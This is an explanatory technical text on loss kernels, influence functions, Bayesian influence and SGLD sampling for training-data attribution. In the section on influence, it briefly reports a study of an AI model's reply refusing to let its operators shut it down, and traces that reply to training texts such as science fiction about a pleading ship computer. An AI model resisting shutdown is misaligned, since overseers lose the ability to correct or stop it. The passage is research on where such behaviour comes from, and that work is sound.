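Its normalised form is the correlation

R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′)),

which lies between −1 and 1. Adam and colleagues set R to zero if either loss does not vary. Unlike K, R stays the same if we multiply all the losses by a positive constant. Neither z nor z′ has to be a training example. With its sign reversed, the same covariance measures influence in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

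Statisticians had already used this matrix for models with an ordinary posterior. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, traces it to work from around 2000 on how sensitive Bayesian estimates are to single observations. The loss kernel differs in that it is centred on one trained network.

A model with three parameters a, b and c shows how the kernel works. Training has set all three to zero, and β = γ = 1. There are three training examples, with losses

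l₁ = l₂ = a²/2 and l₃ = b²/2.

The total loss is a² + b²/2, and the Gaussian adds (a² + b² + c²)/2 to the exponent. The localised posterior is therefore proportional to

exp(−(3/2)a² − b² − (1/2)c²).

This makes a, b and c independent normal variables with variances 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If a normal variable has mean zero and variance v, half its square has variance v²/2. So

- K(1,1) = K(1,2) = 1/18, and R(1,2) = 1
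- K(1,3) = 0
- K(3,3) = 1/8.

The kernel treats examples 1 and 2 as identical and example 3 as unrelated to them. The gradient of every loss is zero at the trained parameters, so comparing loss gradients there would show no relation between any two examples. The kernel detects the relation between examples 1 and 2 because it uses nearby parameter settings.

Example 3 has the larger variance because only one training example constrains b, while two constrain a. No training example depends on c, so a new example with loss c²/2 would have the largest variance, 1/2, and that variance would depend only on γ.

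The kernel also measures partial overlap. Suppose example 4 has loss (a + b)²/2. Its correlation is 0.4 with example 1 and 0.6 with example 3. The correlation with example 3 is higher because b varies more than a and so accounts for more of the change in example 4's loss.

### What the diagonal measures

K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on z. If the loss is a negative log probability and the distribution is the ordinary posterior with β = 1, the average of these variances over the n training examples is the correction term in WAIC, Watanabe's estimate of a Bayesian model's error on new data. WAIC is the error on the training data plus this term. As n grows, the expected sum of the variances approaches 2ν, where ν is a quantity from singular learning theory called the singular fluctuation. So a model's training error understates its error on new data by about 2ν/n.

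In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, where d is the number of parameters, so the variances add up to about d. According to *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024), ν and λ generally differ in singular models, and the geometrical meaning of ν is still unknown. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets ν physically as a measure of how strongly the model's fit to the data fluctuates when the temperature changes.

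Adam and colleagues present the loss kernel as an extension of this sum from a single total to a value for every pair of examples. The theorem motivates the kernel, but it doesn't make the measured diagonal an estimate of generalisation error. When the Gaussian is strong, increasing γ shrinks all the variances, even though the network and its errors stay the same.

The eigenvalues of the full matrix also show how many independent ways the losses vary together. In a regression with four coefficients and a known noise level, Iba found four non-zero eigenvalues, one per coefficient. He also analysed 280 yearly counts of deaths by horse kick in 14 corps of the Prussian army, using a model with one underlying rate for each of 20 years. The matrix had 280 eigenvalues, but only 20 were clearly above zero.

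### Examples that share no parameters

In the worked example, K(1,3) was zero because a and b are independent under the localised posterior. Adam and colleagues prove a general version. Divide the parameters into two groups, w_A and w_B, and suppose that the loss on each training example depends on only one of them. The total loss is then a sum,

nL_n(w) = S_A(w_A) + S_B(w_B).

The squared distance to w* is also a sum of one term for each group. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the localised posterior factorises:

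p(w) = p_A(w_A) · p_B(w_B).

This makes w_A and w_B independent, so a loss that depends only on w_A has zero covariance with one that depends only on w_B.

The proof requires each training example to depend on only one of the two sets of parameters. If the training set is instead three examples with losses a²/2, b²/2 and (a + b)²/2, the first two still share no parameters, but their correlation is now 1/9. The third example links a and b, because raising a increases its loss less if b falls. Two inputs can therefore be correlated without sharing any parameters, if keeping the loss low on other inputs requires their parameters to balance.

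Adam and colleagues concede that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights. They cite polysemanticity, the finding that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The proposition's proof also works, however, for two mechanisms that use perpendicular directions in parameter space, even if both involve every weight, because a round Gaussian looks the same after a rotation. The proof fails if the directions are oblique.

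Zero covariance does not prove that two examples are unrelated, either. Suppose one example has loss a²/2 and another has a loss close to 5 + a for small a. Both losses depend only on a. When a moves up from zero, both rise, but when it moves down by the same amount, the first rises and the second falls. If the two moves are equally likely, their contributions cancel and the covariance is zero.

The losses of two examples can be highly correlated just because the examples share a label. All photographs labelled "terrier" use the last-layer weights that produce the score for that class, so their losses may move together even if earlier layers process them quite differently. Adam and colleagues say that the kernel shows correlation and not causation, and recommend using it to generate hypotheses that other methods can test.

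### The choice of coordinates

The Gaussian has the same width in every direction of the raw parameter space, so the kernel depends on how we scale the parameters. In the worked example, example 4 had a correlation of 0.40 with example 1. If we write a as 10a′ and treat a′ as the parameter, the model can still represent the same functions with the same losses, but the Gaussian now limits a′ instead of a, and the correlation rises to 0.50. If we write a as a′/10 instead, the correlation is 0.02.

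The rescaling objection to sharpness therefore also applies to the loss kernel. The problem is severe in directions where the Gaussian outweighs the loss, but mild where the loss outweighs the Gaussian, because the data then determine how far the network's outputs can move, whatever the units. In practice, γ also changes which similarities appear. Adam and colleagues found that low values group images more by colour and high values more by category.

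They hope a population version of the kernel will solve this. It would use the loss over the whole data distribution and describe the limit of infinite data, as λ does, so it might share λ's invariance under smooth changes of coordinates. They leave defining it to future work.

For regular models, a result of Iba's suggests what it might look like. When β = 1 and the prior has little effect, n times the covariance approaches

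gᵀH⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses at the trained parameters and H is the Hessian of the mean loss. A smooth change of coordinates changes the gradients and the Hessian in ways that cancel, so this limit does not depend on the units. But the formula needs the inverse of H, which does not exist if some direction has zero curvature. Neural networks are full of such directions, so the population kernel is missing exactly where the theory needs it.

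### Comparison with gradients and activations

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, ask how much a small training step that changes the output for one input would also change the output for another. For a network with a single output f, a step that raises f(x) by a small amount s raises f(x′) by about

s · (∇f(x)·∇f(x′)) / |∇f(x)|²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. If the ratio is close to one, the network can hardly change its answer for x without changing its answer for x′. Since the ratio is not symmetric, they also use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which lies between −1 and 1 as R does. The unnormalised dot product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is the neural tangent kernel, which theorists use to study how very wide networks learn.

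These kernels also reflect what a network has learned. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), the kernel changed during training on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. On two simple curve-fitting tasks, it tracked task-relevant similarity rather than how close the inputs were. Meaningful structure in a loss kernel therefore does not by itself show that sampling from the low-loss region was necessary.

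Iba's formula closely relates the two approaches. If the parameters vary only a little and the loss gradients are not close to zero, the loss kernel is approximately gᵀΣg′, where g and g′ are the loss gradients of the two examples and Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters under the localised posterior. When the Gaussian is weak, Σ is close to the inverse Hessian divided by nβ, so directions in which the mean loss is flat count for more. When the Gaussian is very strong, Σ is 1/γ times the identity matrix, and the kernel becomes a plain dot product of loss gradients. With a large γ, sampling therefore takes a lot of compute to approximate something that gradients give directly.

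If the network fits the examples perfectly, their loss gradients are zero and this approximation fails, as it did in the worked example. But the output gradients need not be zero. Suppose that examples 1 and 2 have output a, example 3 has output b, the targets are all zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The cosine between the output gradients is then 1 for examples 1 and 2 and 0 for examples 1 and 3, matching the loss kernel. The worked example therefore counts against comparing loss gradients, but not against gradient methods in general. Sampling does have an advantage if examples 1 and 2 have output a² instead, because their output gradients are then also zero, but their losses, a⁴/2, still rise and fall together when a moves away from zero.

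For a perfect fit with squared error and outputs that are linear in the parameters, we can calculate the kernel exactly:

K(z, z′) = ½(uᵀΣu′)²,

where u and u′ are the two output gradients. Because of the square, the result is never negative. Two examples whose outputs always move in opposite directions therefore get the same score as two whose outputs move together, since either way both predictions become worse at the same time. The cosine of the output gradients would distinguish them.

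Charpiat and colleagues leave the loss out of their measure because they want the measure to describe only the network, and the loss also depends on the training objective and the labels. With noisy labels, the loss gradients that remain after training mostly point in random directions. If two copies of one photograph are labelled "dog" and "not dog", the network gives both the same output, and their output gradients are identical. But whenever the probability of "dog" rises, one loss falls and the other rises, so the loss kernel gives them a negative covariance. The loss kernel compares examples together with their labels, which helps in finding labelling errors but can mislead someone who wants to know which photographs the network treats as similar.

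Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes an input, and comparing them is the most common way to measure similarity. It requires a choice of layer, or of weights for combining several layers. Charpiat and colleagues show that their dot product is itself a comparison of activations. In a network where each weight is used in only one place, it equals

Σᵢ cᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′),

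where aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i and the coefficient cᵢ depends on how strongly the neurons that receive this activation affect the output for both inputs. The network itself thus supplies the weights that a researcher would otherwise have to choose. An activation that later layers ignore gets a coefficient of zero, although it could dominate a direct comparison of that layer. Adam and colleagues regard the relation between similar activations and correlated losses as an open question.

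## How does this comparison become a measure of influence on the model?

The loss kernel measures how closely two examples are related, whereas data attribution is about how the network's output would have changed if training example i had counted slightly more. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to let its operators shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training texts with the highest estimated influence on this reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a piece of science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

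The direct way to find a training example's effect is to retrain the network without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes that this usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with a derivative.

### The classical influence function

Suppose training minimises nL_n(w) + ε·l_i(w), where l_i(w) is the loss on example i and ε is the extra weight we give it. Setting ε = 1 adds a second copy of the example, and ε = −1 removes it. At the new minimum w*(ε), the slope is zero:

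n∇L_n(w*(ε)) + ε∇l_i(w*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

nH · (dw*/dε) + ∇l_i = 0,

where H is the Hessian of the mean loss. The parameters therefore move at the rate −(nH)⁻¹∇l_i. If φ(w) is the output we care about, such as the loss on a test example, the chain rule gives the influence of example i on it:

IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ (nH)⁻¹ ∇l_i.

The vector −∇l_i is the direction in which example i pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move before the loss on the other examples balances that push. They move far in flat directions and only a little in steep ones. The gradient of φ converts this movement into a change in the output.

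Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to robust statistics in 1974, and Dennis Cook used the idea in 1977 to find observations that strongly affect a linear regression. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017.

For a small case, take one parameter a and two training examples with losses

l₁ = (a − 1)²/2 and l₂ = (a + 1)²/2.

The total loss is a² + 1, so training ends at a = 0, where nH = 2 and the two gradients are −1 and 1. The influence of example 1 on the loss of example 2 is −(1)(1/2)(−1) = 1/2. It is positive because example 1 pulls a towards 1, away from the value that minimises the loss of example 2. When φ is a loss, a positive influence is harmful and a negative one is helpful. Some papers compute the effect of removing an example instead, which reverses every sign.

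The formula is a straight-line extrapolation from a very small change in weight. Adding a whole second copy of example 1 moves the minimum only to a = 1/3, and the loss on example 2 rises by 0.39 instead of the 0.5 that the formula gives. In a large dataset, one example is a much smaller share of the total, so the extrapolation is usually less of a problem.

### When the Hessian has no inverse

The inverse Hessian in this formula generally doesn't exist, because neural networks have so many directions of zero curvature. If an example pulls the parameters along a direction in which the total loss is flat, they can move without limit. Even without such a pull, the new minimum is not unique. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that when training stops early, the parameters may not be at a minimum at all, and some eigenvalues of the Hessian may be negative. The inverse reverses the sign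 of the influence along the directions with negative eigenvalues.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number γ to every eigenvalue:

−∇φᵀ (nH + γI)⁻¹ ∇l_i.

A flat direction now has a divisor of γ instead of zero. In the two-example case, γ = 1 lowers the influence from 1/2 to 1/3. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding the penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² to the training loss. With damping, influence therefore estimates the effect on a network kept near w* during retraining, rather than on one retrained freely.

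A small γ does not remove negative eigenvalues, so most recent work also replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but approximates the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so the damped inverse always exists.

### Approximating the inverse

Even a small image classifier with two million parameters has a Hessian with about four trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by using an iterative method, but this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

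Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which exploits the structure of a layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries. The gradient for one weight is the activation at its input times the gradient at its output, so each entry of the block is the average of a product of two activations and two output gradients. EK-FAC's predecessor, K-FAC, treats the activations and the output gradients as independent. Each entry then becomes the average product of the two activations times the average product of the two output gradients. This replaces the trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each, which are easy to invert. K-FAC also ignores any curvature that links different layers.

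EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but remeasures the curvature along each one, using gradients from the network. It then adds the damping and inverts the result. Grosse and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to their multilayer perceptron layers, not to attention, which moves information between words. More data can't remove the errors from the two simplifications.

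*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead shortens the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix that reduces it from one number per parameter to k numbers while roughly preserving dot products. The curvature correction is then the inverse of ΦᵀΦ, where the rows of Φ are the shortened gradients (*Small-to-Large Generalization*, 2025). This matrix has only k rows and columns. TRAK uses gradients of the model's output rather than of its loss, and can average the scores over several trained models.

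A larger k preserves dot products better, but Park and colleagues found that increasing k beyond some point made the scores worse at predicting the results of retraining. They suggest that a small k also acts as a form of regularisation. If k is too small, however, noise can hide the influential examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that reducing d parameters to k numbers shrinks the scores for truly related examples to about k/d of their original size, but shrinks the bound for unrelated ones only to about √(k/d) of its original size. With k/d = 1/100, the scores for related examples shrink a hundredfold and the bound for unrelated ones shrinks tenfold.

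The simplest approximation is gradient similarity, which drops the inverse Hessian and uses the dot product ∇φ·∇l_i, with a minus sign if φ is a loss, to keep the convention above. When γ is very large, the damped formula reduces to this dot product up to scale, as the loss kernel does. The dot product can exaggerate the influence of changes that affect every example. Suppose all the gradients in a dataset share a large component because one direction in parameter space makes the network more confident about everything. Every example then looks influential on every other. The inverse Hessian reduces this component if many training examples constrain that direction. *Steering by Influence* describes the curvature correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

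### The Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian version replaces the single trained network with a distribution over parameters, and the output at w* with the average output under that distribution. With the localised posterior, which favours low loss and closeness to w*, extra weight ε on example i gives

p_ε(w) ∝ exp(−β[nL_n(w) + ε·l_i(w)] − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

Call the right-hand side q_ε(w). The average of φ is a ratio of two integrals:

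E_ε[φ] = N(ε)/Z(ε), with N(ε) = ∫ φ(w) q_ε(w) dw and Z(ε) = ∫ q_ε(w) dw.

Differentiating q_ε with respect to ε multiplies it by −β·l_i(w). At ε = 0, this gives

N′/Z = −β E[φ·l_i] and Z′/Z = −β E[l_i].

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), so

BIF(i, φ) = −β (E[φ·l_i] − E[φ]E[l_i]) = −β Cov[l_i, φ].

If φ is the loss on another example z′, the influence is −β times the loss kernel K(z_i, z′). The derivation requires only that we can differentiate the integrals in this way, so it needs neither a Hessian nor a minimum. The minus sign arises because extra weight on example i makes parameter settings with a high l_i less probable, so if φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. The influence of an example on its own loss is −β times a variance, so it is never positive.

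Statisticians knew this identity before anyone applied it to large networks. In 2017, Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan used posterior covariances to study the robustness of Bayesian models. In *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023), Giordano and Broderick used the influence of each observation to estimate, from a single sampling run, how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. They also found that this variance estimate is generally inconsistent in models with many random effects (separate parameters for separate groups of observations). The derivative itself is exact, so this problem limits one use of the covariances. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) applies the same method, and Iba's W-kernel collects these covariances into a matrix.

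All of this assumes that we can sample the full posterior, which nobody can do for a large network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) replaces the ordinary prior with the Gaussian centred on w*. The influence then describes one trained network and the region around it, and can be estimated with small batches of data, even for language models with billions of parameters. The Gaussian stays centred on the old w* when ε changes, so the method does not allow the network to move to a distant solution. The paper's definition also omits the factor β. This does not change the ranking of examples at a fixed β, but it matters when comparing the size of the influence across temperatures or with the result of retraining.

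### How the two versions are related

Set β = 1 and suppose that w* is a minimum of the mean loss. If the loss is close to quadratic around it, the localised posterior is approximately a Gaussian with covariance matrix A⁻¹, where A = nH + γI. Write H_φ and H_i for the Hessians of φ and l_i. Expanding both functions to second order around w* gives a linear and a quadratic term for each. The linear terms have covariance ∇φᵀA⁻¹∇l_i, and the quadratic terms have covariance ½ tr(H_φA⁻¹H_iA⁻¹), where tr is the trace. A linear and a quadratic term have zero covariance because a Gaussian is symmetric. So

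BIF(i, φ) ≈ −∇φᵀA⁻¹∇l_i − ½ tr(H_φA⁻¹H_iA⁻¹).

The first term is the damped classical influence function. In a regular model, A grows in proportion to n, so the first term shrinks like 1/n and the second like 1/n². If the losses aren't quadratic, third and higher derivatives add further corrections, some as large as the trace term.

In the two-example case with γ = 1, A is 3. The damped influence of example 1 on the loss of example 2 is 1/3, as before. Both second derivatives are 1, so the trace term is −½ · (1/3)² = −1/18, and the Bayesian influence is 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18. This value is exact because the losses are quadratic.

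The two terms correspond to two changes in the distribution. With extra weight ε on example 1, the centre moves from 0 to about ε/3, which raises the average loss on example 2 by about ε/3. The variance also falls, from 1/3 to about 1/3 − ε/9, because the extra weight constrains the value of a more tightly, and this lowers the average loss on example 2 by about ε/18. The classical formula includes only the effect of the centre's movement.

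For other temperatures, including the factor β gives

BIF(i, φ) ≈ −∇φᵀB⁻¹∇l_i − (1/(2β)) tr(H_φB⁻¹H_iB⁻¹), with B = nH + (γ/β)I.

The effective damping is thus γ/β. If we hold this ratio fixed, the trace term shrinks as β grows. With β = γ = 10, the influence in the two-example case is 1/3 − 1/180, very close to the classical value.

In practice, the two methods can use very different damping. To predict the results of retraining an image classifier, Kreer and colleagues set nβ to 200 and γ to 10,000, which corresponds to a damping of 50 in units of the mean loss's curvature. For EK-FAC, they used a damping of 10⁻⁸. Even if the Gaussian approximation were perfect, the two methods would therefore estimate different quantities, and a difference in their scores need not come from the higher-order terms that distinguish the Bayesian version.

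### Influence between tokens, and normalised influence

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Covariance is additive, so the influence of one text on another is the sum of the influences between all pairs of their tokens. For two texts of 150 tokens each, the single score splits into about 22,000 scores, one for each pair. A researcher can then check whether the token "three" in one text affects the prediction of "3" in the other.

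For each parameter setting the sampler draws, one pass through the model gives the loss on every token in a text. Recording these losses is enough to calculate all the covariances. EK-FAC usually gives the influence of each training token on a whole query, because separate gradients for every token would take too much memory. In both methods, the weight applies to the loss on a token, not to the token's presence in the text, so deleting a high-scoring token would not necessarily have the estimated effect.

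Kreer and colleagues also use a normalised influence, which is the loss kernel's correlation R with its sign reversed. In the two-example case each loss has variance 7/18, so the normalised influence is 5/7. Normalising prevents examples with highly variable losses from dominating a ranking. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) prefer correlations for this reason in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, because the unusual inputs they want to detect tend to have highly variable losses. But normalising also removes the size of the effect. If one example's loss moves in step with another's but always varies a hundredth as much, the two have the same correlation with any query, though the first has only a hundredth of the influence. Normalised scores are therefore better for finding related examples than for deciding which ones to remove from a training set.

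### Which change does the score estimate?

Researchers usually introduce influence functions as an estimate of the effect of retraining without one example. Bae and colleagues tested this with networks trained on images of handwritten digits, removing a different random example in each of 20 retraining runs. For a simple multilayer network, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 when they retrained from the original starting point and 0.22 when they continued from the trained parameters. For a 20-layer ResNet, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02.

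They traced most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining from the start can end at a different minimum. Damping keeps the estimate near the old parameters, which real retraining does not do. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the network even when no example has been removed. The errors from the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse were much smaller, though the extrapolation error grew sharply as they removed more examples.

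Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. It replaces the training labels with the network's own predictions, so the current parameters are optimal, and keeps the penalty for moving away from them. It then changes the weight of one example and finds the new optimum. The damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact derivative of this response. With this target, the correlations rose to 0.98 for the multilayer network and 0.81 for the ResNet. The formula therefore approximates the response well, but the response may not be what we want to know about training. Grosse and colleagues share this reservation and expect the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training. The local Bayesian version is likely to miss them too, because it also stays close to w*.

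*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that a single retrained network is the wrong target because training is random. Two runs on identical data differ in their starting parameters and batch order. The paper instead compares the distribution of outcomes with and without an example, for instance through its mean or variance. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point hardly moved the mean prediction but greatly increased the variation between runs, which a score based only on the mean would have missed.

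This view also makes the poor leave-one-out results less damning. Suppose the loss on a test example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one training example changes its mean by 0.001. We would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it just to make the standard error of the difference as small as the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken.

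They also derive the classical formula without assuming a single minimum. Their first result uses unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a small change in an example's weight through every training step. After long enough training, the resulting shift approaches the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof requires a shrinking learning rate, fast convergence near minima and an example whose gradient has no component along flat directions. In a regression on data about concrete, the correlation between the shift and the influence function reached about 90% late in training. Their second result concerns a distribution proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss. As β goes to infinity, moving every sampled network by its influence function gives the best first-order approximation to the distribution without the example. The trace term above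 fades in the same limit.

The Bayesian influence function also estimates a change in a mean, but it averages over the localised posterior instead of over training runs. Kreer and colleagues expect it to predict the effects of retraining if training by stochastic gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. This hypothesis has some basis, since adding suitable noise to gradient descent makes it sample from such a distribution, and earlier work by Stephan Mandt and colleagues and by Chris Mingard and colleagues supports an approximate resemblance. Researchers still have to tune β and γ, because the hypothesis does not determine them.

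It also fits the local version less well than the global one. With a shrinking learning rate, each training run settles near one solution, and much of the variation between runs comes from which solution they reach. The localised posterior instead fluctuates around a single solution and leaves out the others. Its average could still shift in the same direction as the average over runs, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

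The difference matters most when a network fits its data perfectly. In the earlier example with losses l₁ = l₂ = a²/2, both gradients are zero at the trained parameters, so the classical influence of example 1 on example 2 is zero. This is correct for a network retrained to its minimum, because the minimum stays at a = 0 whatever weight example 1 has. The Bayesian influence is −1/18, because extra weight on example 1 reduces the fluctuations in a, which lowers the average loss on example 2. The Bayesian influence describes a real effect on training only if the trained network's parameters fluctuate in a similar way.

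## How are parameter settings drawn from a low-loss region?

The loss kernel and the Bayesian influence function are both covariances under the localised posterior. Computing them means averaging over a distribution proportional to exp(−U(w)), where

U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)|w − w*|².

With one or two parameters, we could evaluate the losses on a fine grid and add up the results. With 100 parameters and only ten values for each, the grid has 10^100 points. We also can't calculate the averages algebraically, because L_n depends on the outputs of a neural network. Instead, we estimate the averages from a sample of parameter settings in which more likely settings appear more often.

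Adding random noise to w* does not give such a sample. Suppose a network has a million parameters and its mean loss rises by |w − w*|²/2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the low-loss region is a ball of radius 0.14. Moving one parameter by 0.001 from w* raises the loss by only 0.0000005. Moving every parameter by 0.001, each up or down at random, moves the network a distance of 1 and raises the loss by 0.5, fifty times the tolerance. Independent noise of standard deviation s raises any quadratic loss by ½s²·tr(H) on average, because the increases along all the directions add up. Smaller noise would keep the loss low, but curvature in real networks is very uneven, so noise small enough for the steepest directions covers little of the region along the flat ones.

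The Metropolis algorithm, from the 1950s, proposes many small random steps and rejects some of those that make the setting less probable. In the long run, it draws settings with the correct probabilities. But each decision to accept or reject a step requires computing the loss on the whole training set, and in many dimensions the steps must be tiny or the algorithm rejects nearly all of them. Using the gradient to guide the steps works much better.

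### Langevin dynamics and SGLD

In 1908 the physicist Paul Langevin wrote down an equation for a particle that moves under a force while the surrounding molecules knock it about. The version used for sampling is

dw = −½∇U(w) dt + dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. To see why this samples from exp(−U), imagine a large cloud of networks that all move in this way, with density p(w). The drift carries the cloud downhill with a flow of −½p∇U. The random motion spreads it from crowded places to empty ones with a flow of −½∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere if ∇p = −p∇U, and this is true when p is proportional to exp(−U). A cloud with this shape therefore keeps it, and a single network, followed for long enough, visits parameter settings in the same proportions.

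Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh made this practical for large datasets in 2011 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It moves in steps of finite size η, and a small random batch of training examples replaces the full dataset. For the localised posterior, one update is

w_new = w − (η/2)[nβ·g(w) + γ(w − w*)] + ξ,

where g(w) is the average loss gradient over the batch and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance η in each parameter. The batch gradient lowers the loss, as in ordinary training. The term with γ pulls the network back towards w*. The noise keeps it from settling at a minimum.

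Suppose there is one parameter, with L_n = w²/2, w* = 0, nβ = 10, γ = 10 and η = 0.01. At w = 0.2, the loss gradient contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the bracket, and the pull towards w* contributes another 2. Multiplying their sum by −η/2 gives a drift of −0.02. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1, five times the size of the drift. A single step is therefore mostly random, and the drift matters only because it acts in the same direction over many steps.

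The exact distribution here has variance 1/(10 + 10) = 0.05. The finite steps do not quite reproduce it. Each update multiplies w by 0.9 and adds noise of variance 0.01, so the long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.01, which gives v = 0.0526. For a direction in which U has curvature a, the same calculation gives

v = 1/(a(1 − ηa/4)).

The error is about 5% when ηa = 0.2. It reaches a factor of two when ηa = 2, and at ηa = 4 the process no longer settles. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

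Estimating the gradient from batches adds a second error. If the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 4 and the batch holds 16 examples, g has a standard deviation of 1. This adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each step and raises the long-run variance to 0.066. The variance of this extra noise is proportional to η², while the deliberate noise has variance η, so the extra noise shrinks faster as the steps get smaller. Welling and Teh proposed shrinking the steps during the run for this reason. The interpretability work uses a fixed step size, which leaves some bias.

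### From draws to a matrix

Adam and colleagues compute a loss kernel as follows.

1. Start C separate copies of the trained network, called chains, at w*.
2. Run b SGLD updates on each chain and discard them.
3. Run T more updates. After each one, compute the loss on every example of interest and store it.
4. Pool the draws from all chains. For each pair of examples, subtract each example's average loss, multiply the deviations at each draw, add up the products and divide by CT − 1.
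5. Divide by the standard deviations if correlations are wanted.

To compute an influence matrix, Kreer and colleagues record the losses on the training examples under study and on the queries, then take the negative of the covariance between the two sets of losses.

Discarding the early draws matters because every chain starts where the mean loss is especially low, and most losses rise together as the chain spreads out. Keeping those draws would make unrelated examples look positively correlated. Pooling the chains creates a similar risk. If one chain moves into a region where the network is worse on every example, its draws raise the correlations across the whole matrix.

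A chain's draws should count only after the effect of its starting point has faded. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the pull towards w* acts, and each update multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηγ/2. The starting point's effect therefore falls to about 37% of its original size after 2/(ηγ) steps. The table shows this calculation for the published settings of one loss-kernel run by Adam and colleagues and four influence runs by Kreer and colleagues. Pythia-2.8B is a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family of open language models.

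| Run | Chains × draws | Discarded per chain | η | nβ | γ | Steps to fade, 2/(ηγ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss kernel, ImageNet | 15 × 500 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Influence, ImageNet | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Influence, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Influence, Pythia-2.8B | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 7,000 | 357 |
| Influence, Pythia timing runs | 4 × 500 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 1,333 |

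The image runs are much longer than the fading time, but the Pythia timing runs are not. With the plain update, a chain of 500 steps reaches only about half of its final variance in the flat directions, so chain length limits the spread there as much as γ does. Preconditioning, which gives each parameter its own step size, would change these times.

Successive draws also resemble each other, so 7,500 of them give less information than 7,500 independent draws would. If the losses on two unrelated images each keep 90% of their deviation from the mean between one draw and the next, the draws estimate the correlation between those losses about as precisely as 790 independent draws would. The standard error is then about 0.04. That is small for a single pair, but a kernel of 10,000 images has 50 million pairs, and many unrelated ones will show a correlation of 0.1 by chance.

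### What it costs

A forward pass computes a network's output and loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient and typically takes about twice as long. Calculating the covariances requires the losses of all the compared examples at the same parameter settings, so each draw includes a forward pass on all of them. Moving the chain requires a gradient, but a random batch is enough to estimate it, because the batch's average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. The batch need not contain any of the examples being compared.

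For the ImageNet loss kernel, the sampler made 9,000 updates with batches of 256 images, which required about 2.3 million image gradients. Using the full training set of about 1.28 million images for every update would have required over 11 billion. Forward passes on 10,000 images at each of 7,500 draws produced 75 million losses. The whole computation took three hours on four A100 graphics processors.

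With N draws, n training examples, q queries and d parameters, sampling takes time proportional to N(n + q)d. Kreer and colleagues compare this with EK-FAC, the standard approximation to the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC must first fit its matrices, which involves decompositions whose time grows with the cube of each layer's width. It then takes time proportional to nqd to score the examples. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and therefore the sampling time, but makes EK-FAC's decompositions take eight times as long. Kreer and colleagues therefore expect sampling to be faster for large models and few queries, which fits their own timings.

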